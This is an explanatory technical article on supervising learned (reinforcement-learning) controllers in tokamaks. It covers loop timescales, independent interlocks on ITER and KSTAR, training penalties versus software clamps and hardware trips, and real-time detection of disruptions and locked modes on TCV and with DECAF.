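# Supervision, Fault Handling and Fallback Around Learned Controllers in Tokamaks

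## How a tokamak is controlled and where neural networks enter

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that confines a plasma, a hot and electrically charged gas, in a magnetic field so that atomic nuclei can fuse and release energy. The plasma does not stay in place by itself, so a plasma control system (PCS) corrects it up to thousands of times a second. The PCS consists of the computers and real-time software that turn plasma measurements into commands for coils, heating and gas. Engineers have traditionally designed the controllers inside a PCS from physical models or tuned them by hand. Since about 2020, several groups have replaced some of these controllers with neural networks and run them on working machines, including TCV in Lausanne and DIII-D in San Diego. A bad command can send the plasma into the wall, so a learned controller needs fault detection, a supervisor that chooses which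 control tasks run, classical controllers to fall back on, and interlocks that can stop the machine whatever the PCS commands.

### The machine and the shot

Toroidal field coils produce a field that runs the long way round the ring. A current through the plasma, up to 2 million amperes on DIII-D, adds a second field, and the combined field lines follow helical paths that confine the plasma. Poloidal field coils push the plasma up, down, in or out and shape its cross-section. Operators describe that shape by its elongation (height divided by width) and triangularity (how D-shaped it is). In many shots the coils also make the plasma's boundary cross itself at an X-point, which guides escaping heat to an armoured region called the divertor.

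Neutral beams heat the plasma by firing fast uncharged atoms into it, and gyrotrons heat it with powerful microwaves. Fuel enters through valves or as frozen pellets. ITER, the international reactor under construction in France, will have many more of these systems to coordinate than most machines. In *Novel aspects of plasma control in ITER*, Humphreys, Ambrosino and colleagues (2015) counted about 45 diagnostic systems that send data to ITER's plasma control system (PCS) and 20 actuator systems that receive commands from it.

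One run of a tokamak is called a shot, or discharge. During ramp-up, the plasma forms and its current rises. The current then stays roughly constant during flat-top, when most of the physics happens. During ramp-down, the PCS lowers the current and heating until the plasma can end safely. A TCV shot lasts a second or two, while the ITER plan that Humphreys and colleagues describe has more than 400 seconds of fusion burn and a ramp-down that keeps the divertor shape for at least 80 seconds.

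### What a disruption costs

A disruption is a sudden loss of confinement and current. The plasma first loses its heat, in the thermal quench, and then its current collapses, which puts large forces on the vessel. Two routes into a disruption matter most for control. In a vertical displacement event (VDE), the PCS loses control of the plasma's vertical position and the plasma drifts into the wall. In the other route, a tearing mode breaks magnetic field lines and reconnects them into islands. The islands normally rotate, and one that stops, called a locked mode, is a common precursor of disruption.

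Operators of research tokamaks can tolerate many disruptions. At EXL-50U, a compact tokamak run by the Chinese company ENN, 95 of 251 recent shots disrupted. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) attributes 77 per cent of those disruptions to vertical displacement events (VDEs). It also cites a ten-year survey of JET, the large European tokamak, where better-designed shots cut the disruption rate from about 15 per cent to below 4 per cent.

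ITER cannot tolerate such rates. Strait, Barr and colleagues write in *Progress in Disruption Prevention for ITER* that the machine may survive only one or two unmitigated disruptions above 8.4 million amperes in its lifetime, and its planned current is 15 million. In the scenario they reproduce, no more than 1 per cent of full-power shots may disrupt, and disruption mitigation, the rapid injection of gas or frozen pellets to spread the energy, must work in 95 to 99 per cent of those cases. Together, these limits allow one to five unmitigated disruptions in ten thousand shots, close to the eventual tolerance they give of one in ten thousand. These are planning figures and ITER's plans change, but present machines are very far from achieving them.

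### Timescales and loop rates

Elongation improves confinement and makes the plasma vertically unstable. The coils that stretch the plasma pull on it from above and below, and if it drifts upward the upper pull strengthens while the lower one weakens. Without correction a small displacement $z_0$ grows exponentially:

$$z(t) = z_0\,e^{\gamma t}$$

The growth rate $\gamma$ depends on the plasma's shape. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) reports growth rates in TCV experiments of 150 per second at an elongation of 1.44 and more than 1,400 per second at 1.9. At the higher rate, a displacement multiplies by 2.7 every 0.7 milliseconds, so a 1 cm error grows past 7 cm in about 1.5 milliseconds. A controller that acted every 5 milliseconds would be too slow, because the plasma would hit the wall before the next command.

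Heating acts more slowly. DIII-D varies a beam's power by switching it on and off, so the effective power is the average over several pulses. In *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D*, Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues (2025) report that a useful change in beam or microwave power takes about 10 milliseconds, and steering a microwave mirror takes about 100. Controlling changes in the plasma's profiles, which describe how temperature, density or current varies from centre to edge, takes more than 100 milliseconds.

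Tearing modes fall in between, though their timescales vary. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, describe a conventionally controlled DIII-D shot in which a large tearing mode appeared at 2.6 seconds and the plasma disrupted at 3.1 seconds. Their own controller uses predictions 25 milliseconds ahead. Heating control therefore has to operate on a scale of tens of milliseconds, even when the mode takes half a second to end the shot.

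The control loop rates on DIII-D and TCV follow from these times. Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) give the rates of DIII-D's two standard magnetic loops in *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, and Rothstein and colleagues give the target range for high-level machine-learning control on DIII-D.

| What has to change | Time available or needed | Loop | Cycle |
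|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical position | 0.7 to 7 ms per 2.7-fold growth (TCV examples) | Fast vertical loop, DIII-D | 0.05 ms (20 kHz) |
| Position, shape and current together | As above | Neural policy, TCV | 0.1 ms (10 kHz) |
| Plasma shape | About 1 ms for a new target to take effect | Shape loop, DIII-D | 0.25 ms (4 kHz) |
| Heating power, tearing-mode avoidance | Tens of ms | High-level machine-learning control, DIII-D | 5 to 50 ms |
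| Profiles | Over 100 ms | Learned-model profile controller, DIII-D | 20 ms |

Strait and colleagues estimate that mitigation may need as little as 30 milliseconds of warning before the thermal quench. Steering the plasma back to safety takes longer and also requires the PCS to identify the type of problem.

### Feedback, PID and learned policies

Humphreys and colleagues explain that computing every coil voltage before the shot and playing the list back practically never works, even for a stable plasma, because conditions vary from shot to shot, errors accumulate, and disturbances push the plasma off course. Feedback deals with this by measuring the result, comparing it with the target and correcting the difference.

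The standard feedback law is PID, for proportional, integral and derivative. With $e$ as the error between target and measurement, the command is

$$u = K_p\,e + K_i\int e\,dt + K_d\,\frac{de}{dt}$$

The proportional term responds to the present error. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing and damps the motion. The integral term adds up past error, so a small, persistent offset produces a growing correction. In a simulation by Xing and colleagues, a model-based classical controller without an integral term never stayed within 5 mm of its target for 20 milliseconds at a stretch, because the model did not quite match the plasma. With an integral term, the controller settled in 79 milliseconds.

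A classical magnetic control system contains several such loops. According to Degrave and colleagues, engineers usually compute a set of coil currents in advance, then design separate PID loops for vertical position, radial position and plasma current so that they do not disturb one another. Engineers usually add an outer loop to control the plasma's shape. This loop needs a real-time reconstruction of the plasma's boundary because no sensor measures the boundary directly. The approach works, but a new plasma shape can require a lot of new design and tuning.

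Reinforcement learning (RL) instead starts from a score. As *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes it, the controller receives observations at each step and chooses actions using a rule called its policy. The designer writes a reward function that gives each step a number, and training adjusts the policy to collect as much reward as possible over a simulated run. EXL-50U uses a simple reward, the previous distance from the midplane minus the present one, so any movement towards the target scores positively. The much larger policy on TCV takes in 92 sensor readings plus the target values and outputs 19 coil voltages.

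Once training ends, engineers normally freeze the network, and the PCS computes no reward during the shot. The network then runs as a fixed formula, with about 266,000 parameters in the TCV case, compared with three in a PID loop. Tracey and colleagues found that RL controllers tend to leave a steady offset, and they reduced it by feeding the accumulated error to the network, which amounts to adding an integral term.

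In seven representative plasma shots on EXL-50U, the RL controller held the vertical position to within 1 to 5 mm on average, about as well as the PID loop and with less coil effort. The machine's own operators reported these figures, and the RL controller was in control only during set windows (200 milliseconds in the shot they show in detail).

### Why training in simulation carries no guarantee

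A policy learns only from the conditions that the simulator produces, so designers deliberately vary them. Subbotin and colleagues started their simulated runs with central temperatures between 1,000 and 5,000 electronvolts, shifted the initial coil currents by up to 100 amperes, and added noise to the sensor signals. They state that the range of variation defines the region in which the controller can be expected to be robust.

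Learned control policies have also been tested outside their training conditions. In DIII-D shot 201382, the heating power was higher than in the reference shot used for training. The policy held the plasma's centre on target, but its coil currents were 15 per cent lower in total and the outer boundary moved much closer to the wall. Another policy, trained on a weakly heated plasma, still controlled a strongly heated one, with larger errors that vanished when the beams switched off. A second generation of policies, trained with a different treatment of plasma pressure, no longer showed the effect. The loss of accuracy was gradual in these cases, which is encouraging, but the researchers learned this by running the shots, and the training could not have guaranteed it.

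Simulators also represent some plasma conditions poorly. Degrave and colleagues knew of such regions in their simulator, and wrote the reward and stopping conditions so that the policy would learn to avoid them. This approach helps only with errors that are already known.

A classical controller also relies on an approximate model, but an engineer can usually calculate from that model whether disturbances will die away and how much model error the control loop can tolerate. Degrave and colleagues leave the corresponding analysis of their network to future work. A plain policy network also outputs a voltage for any input, including inputs unlike its training data, without indicating that they are unfamiliar. Subbotin and colleagues suggest that a power plant could define normal operation narrowly and treat everything outside it as a failure that activates machine protection. Something other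 than the policy would then have to detect when the plant leaves normal operation.

### Three places for a learned component

Rothstein and colleagues sort control algorithms by level. Low-level algorithms compute hardware commands such as power-supply voltages, mid-level algorithms translate general requests into specific ones, and high-level algorithms work toward a goal such as a given plasma pressure. How much harm a neural network can do depends heavily on its level.

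**Direct coil control.** The TCV policy and the DIII-D policies of Subbotin and colleagues command the coils directly. A wrong voltage lasting a few milliseconds can cause a VDE in an elongated plasma. Only the power supplies, with their voltage limits, and the interlocks outside the PCS sit below such a network, though designers can keep more of the conventional control system running. On DIII-D, the standard 20 kHz vertical loop can run beside the policy. In shot 201382 the team switched it off only at 3 seconds, with no visible loss of control quality. At EXL-50U, the network controlled a single coil circuit with a bounded voltage for a preset time window, after which the ordinary PCS took over again.

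**Choice of targets.** The network of Seo and colleagues sets the total beam power and the triangularity, and existing DIII-D loops work out the coil currents and the power of each of the eight beams. Over tens or hundreds of milliseconds, a bad choice can push the plasma across a stability limit, or cut the heating until the plasma drops out of H-mode, the high-confinement regime that ITER's baseline plan relies on. The lower loops continue to control position and shape, and a mid-level algorithm can reject a beam request that exceeds its configured limits. However, these layers cannot detect a request that is within limits but wrong for the plasma's current state, and will carry it out accurately.

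Some neural networks only make predictions and do not command actuators. One on DIII-D estimates the chance of an edge-localised mode, a burst of heat and particles from the plasma's edge, and a separate algorithm decides how to respond. A false alarm can cause a needless correction, while a missed event leaves the other controllers with the same information they would have had without the network. The whole ordinary control system remains in place beneath the network. The safety of this arrangement depends on how the algorithm responds to the estimate. For a tearing-mode predictor on the same machine, a probability above 10 per cent triggers a mild response, re-aiming one gyrotron. If the same probability triggered a ramp-down, a false alarm would end the shot early.

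### One control cycle

A pass from sensor to power supply goes through the layers below. The hardware named is DIII-D's, and not every machine implements each layer as separate software. Interlocks run separately from all these layers.

1. **Sensors:** magnetic probes, flux loops and current meters measure the field around the plasma and the currents in the coils.
2. **Input checks:** software filters the signals and flags any that are missing, stale or impossible.
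3. **State estimation:** a reconstruction code fits the plasma's boundary to the measurements, a step that a network working on raw signals skips.
4. **Supervisor:** it chooses which control tasks run, given the state of plasma and hardware.
5. **Controller:** a PID loop or a neural network turns measurements and targets into requests.
6. **Actuator manager:** it divides coils, heating and gas among the tasks that need them.
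7. **Command limits:** software holds each command between a fixed minimum and maximum.
8. **Power supply:** switching circuits called choppers turn the command into a coil voltage, and the next shape-control cycle starts 250 microseconds after the last.

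## Keeping machine protection independent of plasma control

Tokamak designers decide early which protections must still work when the plasma control system (PCS) crashes, acts on faulty sensor data, or sends harmful commands from a neural network inside it. A protection that runs on the same computers as the PCS, or depends on the PCS to report a problem, can fail along with it. Designers therefore give the most important protections their own logic and wiring, and often their own sensors.

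*Plant Control Design Handbook* (Journeaux, 2011) defines the terms that ITER's suppliers use. An interlock is one or more preventive or protective actions for investment protection, which means preventing material damage that would add significant cost or delay. A trip is an automatic protective action triggered when a quantity leaves its defined limits. Safety refers to hazards to people, including nuclear hazards. A melted wall tile would be an investment problem, while a release of radioactive tritium would be a safety problem.

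### ITER's three tiers

ITER assigns operation, investment protection and safety to separate systems. *Status of the ITER Plasma Control System Conceptual Design* (Winter, Campbell and colleagues, 2009) describes how their limits fit together. The plasma control system (PCS) keeps the plasma within a range that lies inside the wider range allowed by the Central Interlock System (CIS). If the plasma reaches the outer limit before the PCS recovers it or shuts it down, the CIS terminates it rapidly. The Central Safety System (CSS) acts if both have failed and people or the environment are in danger.

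The plasma control system (PCS) is the first line of protection, and any learned controller would run inside it. The 2009 design had about 5,000 data channels on a real-time network with a cycle of about 1 millisecond. During a shot, the PCS commands all the plant systems it needs and can switch to a prepared backup plan or carry out a soft stop, which ramps the current down with as little stress on components as possible. Raupp and Rapson (2016), in *Preliminary Exception Handling Analysis for the ITER Plasma Control System*, add that the PCS should shut the plasma down on its own in critical situations and help the interlocks end a pulse. The PCS can request disruption mitigation, but only the central interlock system (CIS) can trigger it.

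The CIS protects the investment in the machine. According to Grillot (2025), in *ITER*, the interlocks must prevent failed components and incorrect operation from degrading the machine's integrity or availability. Harmful commands from a neural network would count as incorrect operation. Local interlocks protect individual systems, such as the magnets, and the CIS coordinates them when a fault in one system requires action in another. The subsystems of Tore Supra, a French tokamak, also had their own protections, but Saint-Laurent, Moreau and colleagues (2007), in *Machine Protection and Advanced Plasma Control in Tore Supra Tokamak*, wrote that the full device needed a more integrated level of protection as well.

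Brans (2020), in *Advancing the ITER interlock system*, describes three kinds of interlock hardware:

- **Slow interlocks** use programmable logic controllers, a type of industrial computer, and respond in 100 milliseconds to 1 second. If one fails, it goes into a known safe state.
- **Fast interlocks** use field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers configure for a particular task. Brans gives their reaction time as 100 to 300 milliseconds, whereas slides from CERN (2013) give 100 microseconds to 300 milliseconds. The wider range fits the newer hardware better, since a 2026 prototype repeats its checks every 100 microseconds.
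- **Hardwired interlocks** directly connect the systems that power and protect the magnets, without central coordination.

Later slides from CERN (2016) set a strict reliability target for the fast hardware: less than one dangerous failure in ten million hours.

Some protections, such as those for the magnets, need direct wiring. In a quench, part of a superconducting coil stops superconducting and its resistance produces intense heat. The plasma controller has no part in ITER's quench response. ITER's *Magnet protection system to step into the spotlight* explains that the fastest detector samples coil voltages 1,000 times a second and must request a discharge within 1.5 seconds. The detector makes the request by opening a current loop that runs through all the equipment involved, so the signal reaches the power converters and discharge resistors almost simultaneously. The current in the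 toroidal field coils then drops from 68,000 amperes to about 5,000 in 30 seconds.

Some faults leave time for the plasma control system (PCS) to end the pulse before the interlocks act. *Configurable real-time emergency pulse termination system for investment protection* (Karkinsky, Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes a function that gives the PCS a deadline for doing so. The hardware recognises 42 fault codes and keeps a countdown for each of 32 protective actions. A new fault can shorten a countdown but cannot lengthen it. For example, if one fault allows 60 seconds before a magnet discharge and another fault 20 seconds later allows only 10, the countdown drops from 40 seconds to 10. If it reaches zero, the hardware requests the discharge even if the PCS has not finished its ramp-down.

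Two copies of this hardware will sit in separate server rooms and receive fault codes over a dedicated wired link. They will also monitor the PCS's heartbeat, a regular signal that it is running, and report active faults to the PCS. The team has validated a prototype on a test platform, but not with an ITER plasma, because ITER has not yet produced one.

ITER describes its interlock and safety systems as fully independent of its conventional control system. In practice, the systems exchange information, and Brans notes that control-room operators may override the central interlock system (CIS) with corrective actions. The CIS is independent in that it can stop the machine without authorization from the plasma control system (PCS).

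The CSS protects people and the environment. Grillot counts about 300 nuclear safety functions and more than 40,000 signals, and describes a separate system for the non-radiological hazards found in any industrial plant. The hardware consists of redundant sets of solid-state logic and highly available industrial controllers. Grillot gives no response times. The French nuclear safety authority must license the nuclear functions, so there is a practical reason to keep them separate from plasma control. Engineers should be able to retrain a network in the PCS without reopening the safety case if the case never relied on that network.

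### Interlocks on present machines

KSTAR, a superconducting tokamak in South Korea, has gradually made its fast interlock less dependent on the PCS. Kim, Tak and Hong describe the changes in *The Implementation of KSTAR Fast Interlock System Using c-RIO*. In the 2009 version, the central control system received its heating-stop signal from the PCS and acted within 200 milliseconds. From 2012, the interlock used the plasma current directly, and the 2014 version added temperature faults from the wall and from the armour that shields it from the neutral beams.

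The fourth version of the interlock runs its logic on an FPGA 100,000 times a second. From 210 milliseconds into the shot, it stops the heating if the plasma current is below a threshold, because a neutral beam shines through to the opposite wall when there is too little plasma to absorb it. It also stops the heating if the PCS faults or the wall overheats. Temperature faults reach the interlock through a general control-software network, so the temperature check depends on more software than the plasma-current check does.

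The FPGA also monitors a PCS heartbeat that should change every millisecond, and registers a fault after about 2 milliseconds without a change. *The Implementation and operation of the 4th version* (Kim, Tak and Hong) reports that the system worked without problems throughout the 2018 campaign, although the plasma-current threshold needed review.

Coils need limits on force as well as current. The force between two coils depends on the product of their currents, so two coils can overload a support even when each is within its current limit. Slides from PPPL, the Princeton laboratory that operates the NSTX tokamak, describe an interlock that calculates the forces and stresses in the supports of two coil sets. Other interlocks limit the length and frequency of pulses, or withdraw permission for the power supplies if the cooling water is too warm or flows too slowly.

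No public document appears to describe TCV's hardware interlocks in similar detail. The learned-control papers on DIII-D describe software limits inside the PCS, which do not provide the same independence as hardware interlocks. The interlock documents cover gas limits less thoroughly. KSTAR's list of heating-stop conditions includes no gas limits, but the 2016 CERN slides show a separate fast interlock controller for ITER's fuelling system.

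### Penalties, clamps and trips

A limit on coil current, say 2,500 amperes, can be built into the training reward, the plasma control system software or the power-supply protection. Papers on learned control may call all three "limits" or "constraints", but the three work at different times and fail in different ways.

**Penalty during training.** The designer can subtract reward or end the simulated run when the simulated current exceeds 2,500 amperes. Such rules don't operate during a real shot. Tracey and colleagues list excessive control-coil current as an example of a condition for ending a run. In *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026), a run ends when the spread between the central solenoid's currents grows by more than 9,500 amperes.

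Even in training, a penalty may not stop a policy from crossing a limit. *Active Disruption Avoidance and Trajectory Design for Tokamak Ramp-downs* (2024) uses penalties inspired by logarithmic barriers, which grow without bound as a solution approaches a limit. The paper caps the penalty to avoid numerical problems, so a policy could still cross the limit if enough reward elsewhere offset the penalty.

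**Clamp in the PCS.** Software can change a command before it reaches the power supply. A simple cap on voltage does not protect the example coil, as the equation for an isolated coil shows:

$$V = L\frac{dI}{dt} + RI$$

Here $V$ is the voltage, $I$ the current, $L$ the inductance and $R$ the resistance. With a constant voltage, the current in a copper coil eventually settles at $V/R$. A superconducting coil has almost no resistance, so even a small constant voltage keeps raising the current, and so the software has to measure or predict the current to enforce a limit of 2,500 amperes.

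Frattolillo, Mele and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of an ITER-relevant QP-based Current Limit Avoidance algorithm*, tested such software on TCV. At each step, their algorithm predicts where the coil currents will settle. If all of them will stay within their limits, it changes nothing. Otherwise it looks for the correction that minimises

$$\delta y^T W\,\delta y + \delta I^T Q\,\delta I$$

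while keeping the predicted currents within their limits. $\delta y$ is the resulting change in plasma shape, $\delta I$ is the change in coil currents, and the matrices $W$ and $Q$ set how much each change matters. In effect, the algorithm moves current from an overloaded coil to others while disturbing the plasma as little as possible.

The team tested the algorithm in three shots of one TCV scenario, using artificially low limits to keep a margin from the real ones. In one shot, they lowered the limit on a shaping coil by 250 amperes every 0.2 seconds, and the algorithm brought the current back within the moving limit, though the plasma's shape became less accurate. These results support the method for conventional control, but it would not transfer directly to the neural policy that Degrave and colleagues ran on TCV. The algorithm adjusts the targets of TCV's conventional magnetic controller,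 using a model of that controller's response. A network that outputs coil voltages directly has no such intermediate targets.

Penalties and clamps can also cover different quantities. *High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model for Reinforcement Learning-based Control in HL-3 Tokamak* (2024) describes software on the Chinese tokamak that clips sudden changes in the voltage command. The power supplies also allow each coil current to cross zero only once, and the policy receives a penalty of −1 in training if a predicted current crosses more often. Clipping the voltage changes does not prevent a second crossing.

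A clamp can fail if the plasma control system (PCS) crashes or receives a bad measurement. If the current sensor reads 10 per cent low, for example, the PCS receives a reading of 2,430 amperes when the actual current is 2,700, and does not act. A hardware trip with a separate sensor can still shut off the power supply.

Engineers usually set trips above the software limits so that the gentler protection acts first. The PPPL slides list typical NSTX margins above the planned maximum of 1 per cent for the control software, 2 to 5 per cent for further protection devices and 15 per cent for the electrical feeder. If the planned maximum were 2,500 amperes, the control software would act at 2,525 amperes and a trip with a 5 per cent margin would act at 2,625 amperes. The table uses these settings for the clamp and the trip.

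| Limit | Actual current 2,700 A, PCS sensor correct | Actual current 2,700 A, PCS sensor 10% low |
|---|---|---|
| Training penalty | No effect during the shot | No effect during the shot |
| PCS clamp | Tries to reduce the current, at some cost to plasma shape | Does not act |
| Trip with separate sensor | Shuts off the supply, since the clamp has failed to hold the current down | Shuts off the supply |

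The trip protects the coil, but it also means the coil can no longer help hold the plasma in place. Frattolillo and colleagues warn that even reaching a current limit can cause a loss of control and a major disruption.

### Whether an interlock makes an unverified controller acceptable

One argument for trying an unverified controller is that an independent interlock will catch its mistakes. This is partly right, because a current or temperature trip responds to the physical quantity it measures, whether a PID loop or a neural network caused the problem. Engineers can therefore set the trip without understanding the network. On a research machine that runs short shots and can tolerate disruptions, this protection may be enough to justify an experiment.

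A trip can itself cause damage and lost operating time. Karkinsky and colleagues warn that immediate termination puts large mechanical and thermal loads on the tokamak and seriously reduces its availability. According to ITER, rapid discharges stress the magnets, so its protection system uses a slower discharge of 30 to 120 minutes when it can. Switching off the heating also carries some risk. Winter and colleagues note that a partial loss of heating can lead to instabilities or disruptions unless the plasma control system brings the plasma back to a stable state.

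The number of trips therefore matters, even if every trip works. If a learned controller on ITER caused one trip in every 50 full-power shots, and each trip ended in a disruption, the disruption rate would be 2 per cent, twice the limit that Strait and colleagues give for all causes combined. If mitigation worked 95 per cent of the time, one shot in 1,000 would end in an unmitigated disruption, ten times the eventual tolerance of one in 10,000. At 99 per cent, the rate would still be twice the tolerance. The interlock reduces the harm from each mistake, but the controller must still trigger it only rarely.

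Interlocks also miss some dangerous plasma states. In the DIII-D shot that Seo and colleagues describe, a large tearing mode was present for half a second before the disruption. An interlock like KSTAR's, which checks plasma current, temperatures and the PCS's condition, might detect no fault during that time. The heartbeat would not help either, because a PCS sending bad commands still produces a normal heartbeat.

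ITER plans to add interlock modules for plasma-related protection, which could cover more of these cases. But Journeaux requires interlocks to be no more complex than necessary, and recognising a dangerous plasma often means combining and interpreting many measurements. The more of this an interlock does, the harder it is to verify. In *Design of the ITER Plasma Control System for Disruption Prevention and Mitigation*, Humphreys, Ambrosino and colleagues instead assign much of the work to the PCS, which must keep the plasma away from vertical instability, tearing modes and radiation limits. If a learned controller runs in the same PCS, the checks for these conditions need to work without relying on the network's own assessment of the plasma.

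## Detecting off-normal events in real time

An off-normal event is a plasma or hardware condition outside the planned course of a shot, such as a growing tearing mode or a gyrotron that switches off. Before the PCS can respond, software has to identify the event from noisy measurements, for example by determining that a mode has locked. If this software runs separately from the controllers, it can raise an alarm even if a neural network keeps sending commands that look normal.

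### From a measurement to a declared event

Few dangerous conditions have their own sensor, so detection starts with estimating them from other measurements. On TCV, the software detects rotating modes by computing the sum and difference of the signals from two magnetic coils on opposite sides of the ring. A mode that repeats an odd number of times around the ring produces signals of opposite sign at the two coils, so it appears in the difference, while an even-numbered mode appears in the sum.

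The software then compares the estimate with a threshold. Suppose it does so 1,000 times a second, and noise alone crosses the threshold in one sample out of 1,000. A two-second shot would contain about two false alarms. If the software required three crossings in a row, a rule engineers call persistence, and the noise in each sample were independent, a false alarm would occur about once in 500,000 shots. The rule would delay detection by 2 milliseconds. Real noise often lasts for several samples, so persistence prevents fewer false alarms than this calculation suggests.

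With a single threshold, a signal hovering near it would switch the event on and off repeatedly, and the PCS might keep changing its response. Hysteresis prevents this by using separate levels for starting and ending an event. For instance, a locked-mode event might start when the amplitude rises above 0.12 millitesla and end only when it falls below 0.10 millitesla.

The result is a discrete state, such as "locked mode" or "no locked mode", which simple rules can use to choose a response.

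### The TCV state monitor

*Real-time plasma state monitoring and supervisory control on TCV*, by Blanken, Felici and colleagues, describes a design that separates monitoring the plasma from deciding how to respond. Reconstruction codes estimate the plasma's state, a monitor converts the estimates into discrete states, and a supervisor uses those states to set priorities for the control tasks. Earlier systems on DIII-D and KSTAR linked individual diagnostics directly to particular responses, so engineers had to edit the control code to change a trigger.

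The monitor consists of many small finite state machines. Each one tracks a single quantity, is in one state at a time, and changes state only when a specified condition holds. One tracks the rotation of the 2/1 tearing mode, which forms where field lines go round the ring twice the long way for each turn the short way. Its states are fast, slow and locked. In the conditions below, $f$ is the mode's frequency, $A$ is its amplitude, and $A_{LM}$ is the amplitude of the non-rotating field that a locked mode produces. The subscripts FS and SL mark the fast–slow and slow–locked thresholds, and the small margins $\varepsilon$ provide the hysteresis.

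| Change of state | Condition |
|---|---|
| Fast to slow | $f < f_{FS}$ and $A > A_{FS} + \varepsilon_A$ |
| Slow to fast | $f > f_{FS} + \varepsilon_f$ or $A < A_{FS}$ |
| Fast or slow to locked | $f < f_{SL}$ or $A_{LM} > A_{LM,thresh} + \varepsilon_A$ |
| Locked to slow | $f_{SL} + \varepsilon_f < f < f_{FS} + \varepsilon_f$ and $A_{LM} < A_{LM,thresh}$ |
| Locked to fast | $f > f_{FS} + \varepsilon_f$ and $A_{LM} < A_{LM,thresh}$ |

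Either signal alone can trigger the locked state, but both must recover before it ends. This caution is useful because TCV's frequency tracker covers only 500 hertz to 10 kilohertz, so it cannot track a nearly stationary mode.

TCV filters its signals, where another design might count consecutive samples. Low-pass filters remove variations faster than 100 hertz from the mode's amplitude and frequency, and a 50-hertz filter smooths its acceleration. The monitor runs 1,000 times a second, but the filters add delay. About 10 milliseconds pass between a physical event and the supervisor's decision, which Blanken and colleagues consider adequate for their experiments.

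In TCV shot 57382, the monitor detected a 2/1 mode at about 0.33 seconds and its locking at 0.69 seconds. The mode later began rotating again, and the monitor flagged a vertical displacement event before the plasma disrupted. In shot 59183, after the team injected neon, a mode locked and unlocked repeatedly between 1.6 and 2 seconds. The monitor registered a locked mode, but the changes were too quick for the real-time analysis to follow. These two shots show that the software works, but they are too few to estimate a detection rate.

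Users choose the thresholds, and Blanken and colleagues concede that this makes the physical meaning of the states arbitrary. A "large" mode on TCV is one that produces a large signal at the coils, whatever the width of the island inside the plasma. The same threshold would therefore have a different physical meaning on a machine whose coils are at a different distance from the plasma.

### DECAF and chains of events

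DECAF (Disruption Event Characterization and Forecasting), a code led by researchers at Columbia University, identifies the sequence of events leading to a disruption. It relies mainly on physical models and explicit thresholds, while statistical disruption predictors learn directly from past shots. *Disruption event characterization and forecasting in tokamaks* (Sabbagh, Berkery and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs one such sequence from NSTX. A large-scale instability came first, and a VDE followed 7 milliseconds later. After another 5 milliseconds, the plasma was about to touch the wall. Its density then fell too low, its current deviated from the requested value, and it disrupted a little over 30 milliseconds after the sequence began. Detecting the first event would have given the PCS much more time to respond than detecting the last.

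DECAF grades its warnings from Level 1 to Level 3. A Level 2 warning can start an attempt to avoid the disruption, and a Level 3 warning means that a disruption is imminent. *First Demonstration of Disruption Avoidance by Real-Time Physics-Based Disruption Event Characterization* (Sabbagh, Bustos-Ramirez and colleagues, 2025) states that a Level 3 warning should come at least 50 milliseconds before the disruption, the nominal time that ITER needs for mitigation. If an event's own detector gives its warning too late, the team builds a forecaster for that event.

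The real-time version on KSTAR covered two events in 2022 and eight by 2025. *First Demonstration of Tokamak Disruption Avoidance by Disruption Event Characterization and Forecasting* (Sabbagh, 2025) reports that on 15 January 2025 the system helped a plasma that would otherwise have disrupted continue until operators deliberately ended it. The team repeated the result two days later under different conditions.

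The time that detection can take varies greatly between events:

| Event | Signal and test | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| VDE | Vertical displacement, velocity and their product above thresholds | About 20 ms in the example below |
| Rotating tearing mode | Amplitude and frequency from magnetic sensors | Often hundreds of ms |
| Locked mode | Non-rotating magnetic field above a threshold | Tens of ms after locking in one KSTAR shot |
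| Approach to the density limit | Density as a fraction of the limit | Depends on how fast density rises or current falls |
| Radiative collapse | Radiated power and the temperature profile | About 0.7 s for KSTAR temperature-collapse warnings |
| Actuator trip | Requested output compared with delivered output | A few ms for a coil, tens of ms for heating |
| Diagnostic failure | Missing, frozen or inconsistent signal | As little as one control cycle |

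### Vertical displacement events

The exponential growth of a vertical displacement leaves little room for slow detection. Suppose a plasma starts 1 millimetre off target, its displacement grows at 200 per second, and 5 centimetres is too far to recover. The time to get there is

$$t = \frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\frac{z}{z_0} = \frac{\ln 50}{200\ \text{s}^{-1}} \approx 20\ \text{ms}$$

A supervisor with a 20-millisecond cycle can make at most one decision. If it makes that decision halfway through, the plasma is only 7 millimetres off target and may not yet have crossed a threshold.

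A faster cycle helps only if the detection delay is also short. With a threshold of 1 centimetre, the displacement takes 11.5 milliseconds to reach it, which leaves 8 milliseconds to respond. The 10-millisecond delay that TCV's supervisor tolerates is longer than that. Lowering the threshold to 5 millimetres would leave 1.5 milliseconds after the same delay, but would also increase the risk of false alarms. The fast vertical loop therefore has to stabilise the plasma, and the supervisor is mainly useful for keeping the plasma away from shapes that the loop cannot hold.

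Displacement alone is a poor test, because a displaced plasma may already be on its way back. TCV and DECAF therefore also use the product of displacement and velocity:

$$Z_e\,\frac{dZ_e}{dt}$$

The product $Z_e \dot{Z}_e$, where $Z_e$ is the vertical position error, is positive when the plasma moves away from its target in either direction and negative when it returns. When the displacement grows exponentially at rate $\gamma$, the product equals $\gamma Z_e^2$ and grows at rate $2\gamma$.

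In *DECAF cross-device characterization of tokamak disruptions*, Zamkovska, Sabbagh and colleagues (2024) explain that DECAF compares the displacement, the velocity and their product with several thresholds each, adds up the resulting points, and converts the total into a warning level. Using magnetic measurements taken 10,000 times a second made detection more accurate than in the earlier version, which took the position from an equilibrium code. The thresholds differ between machines, and the team sets them from experimental data.

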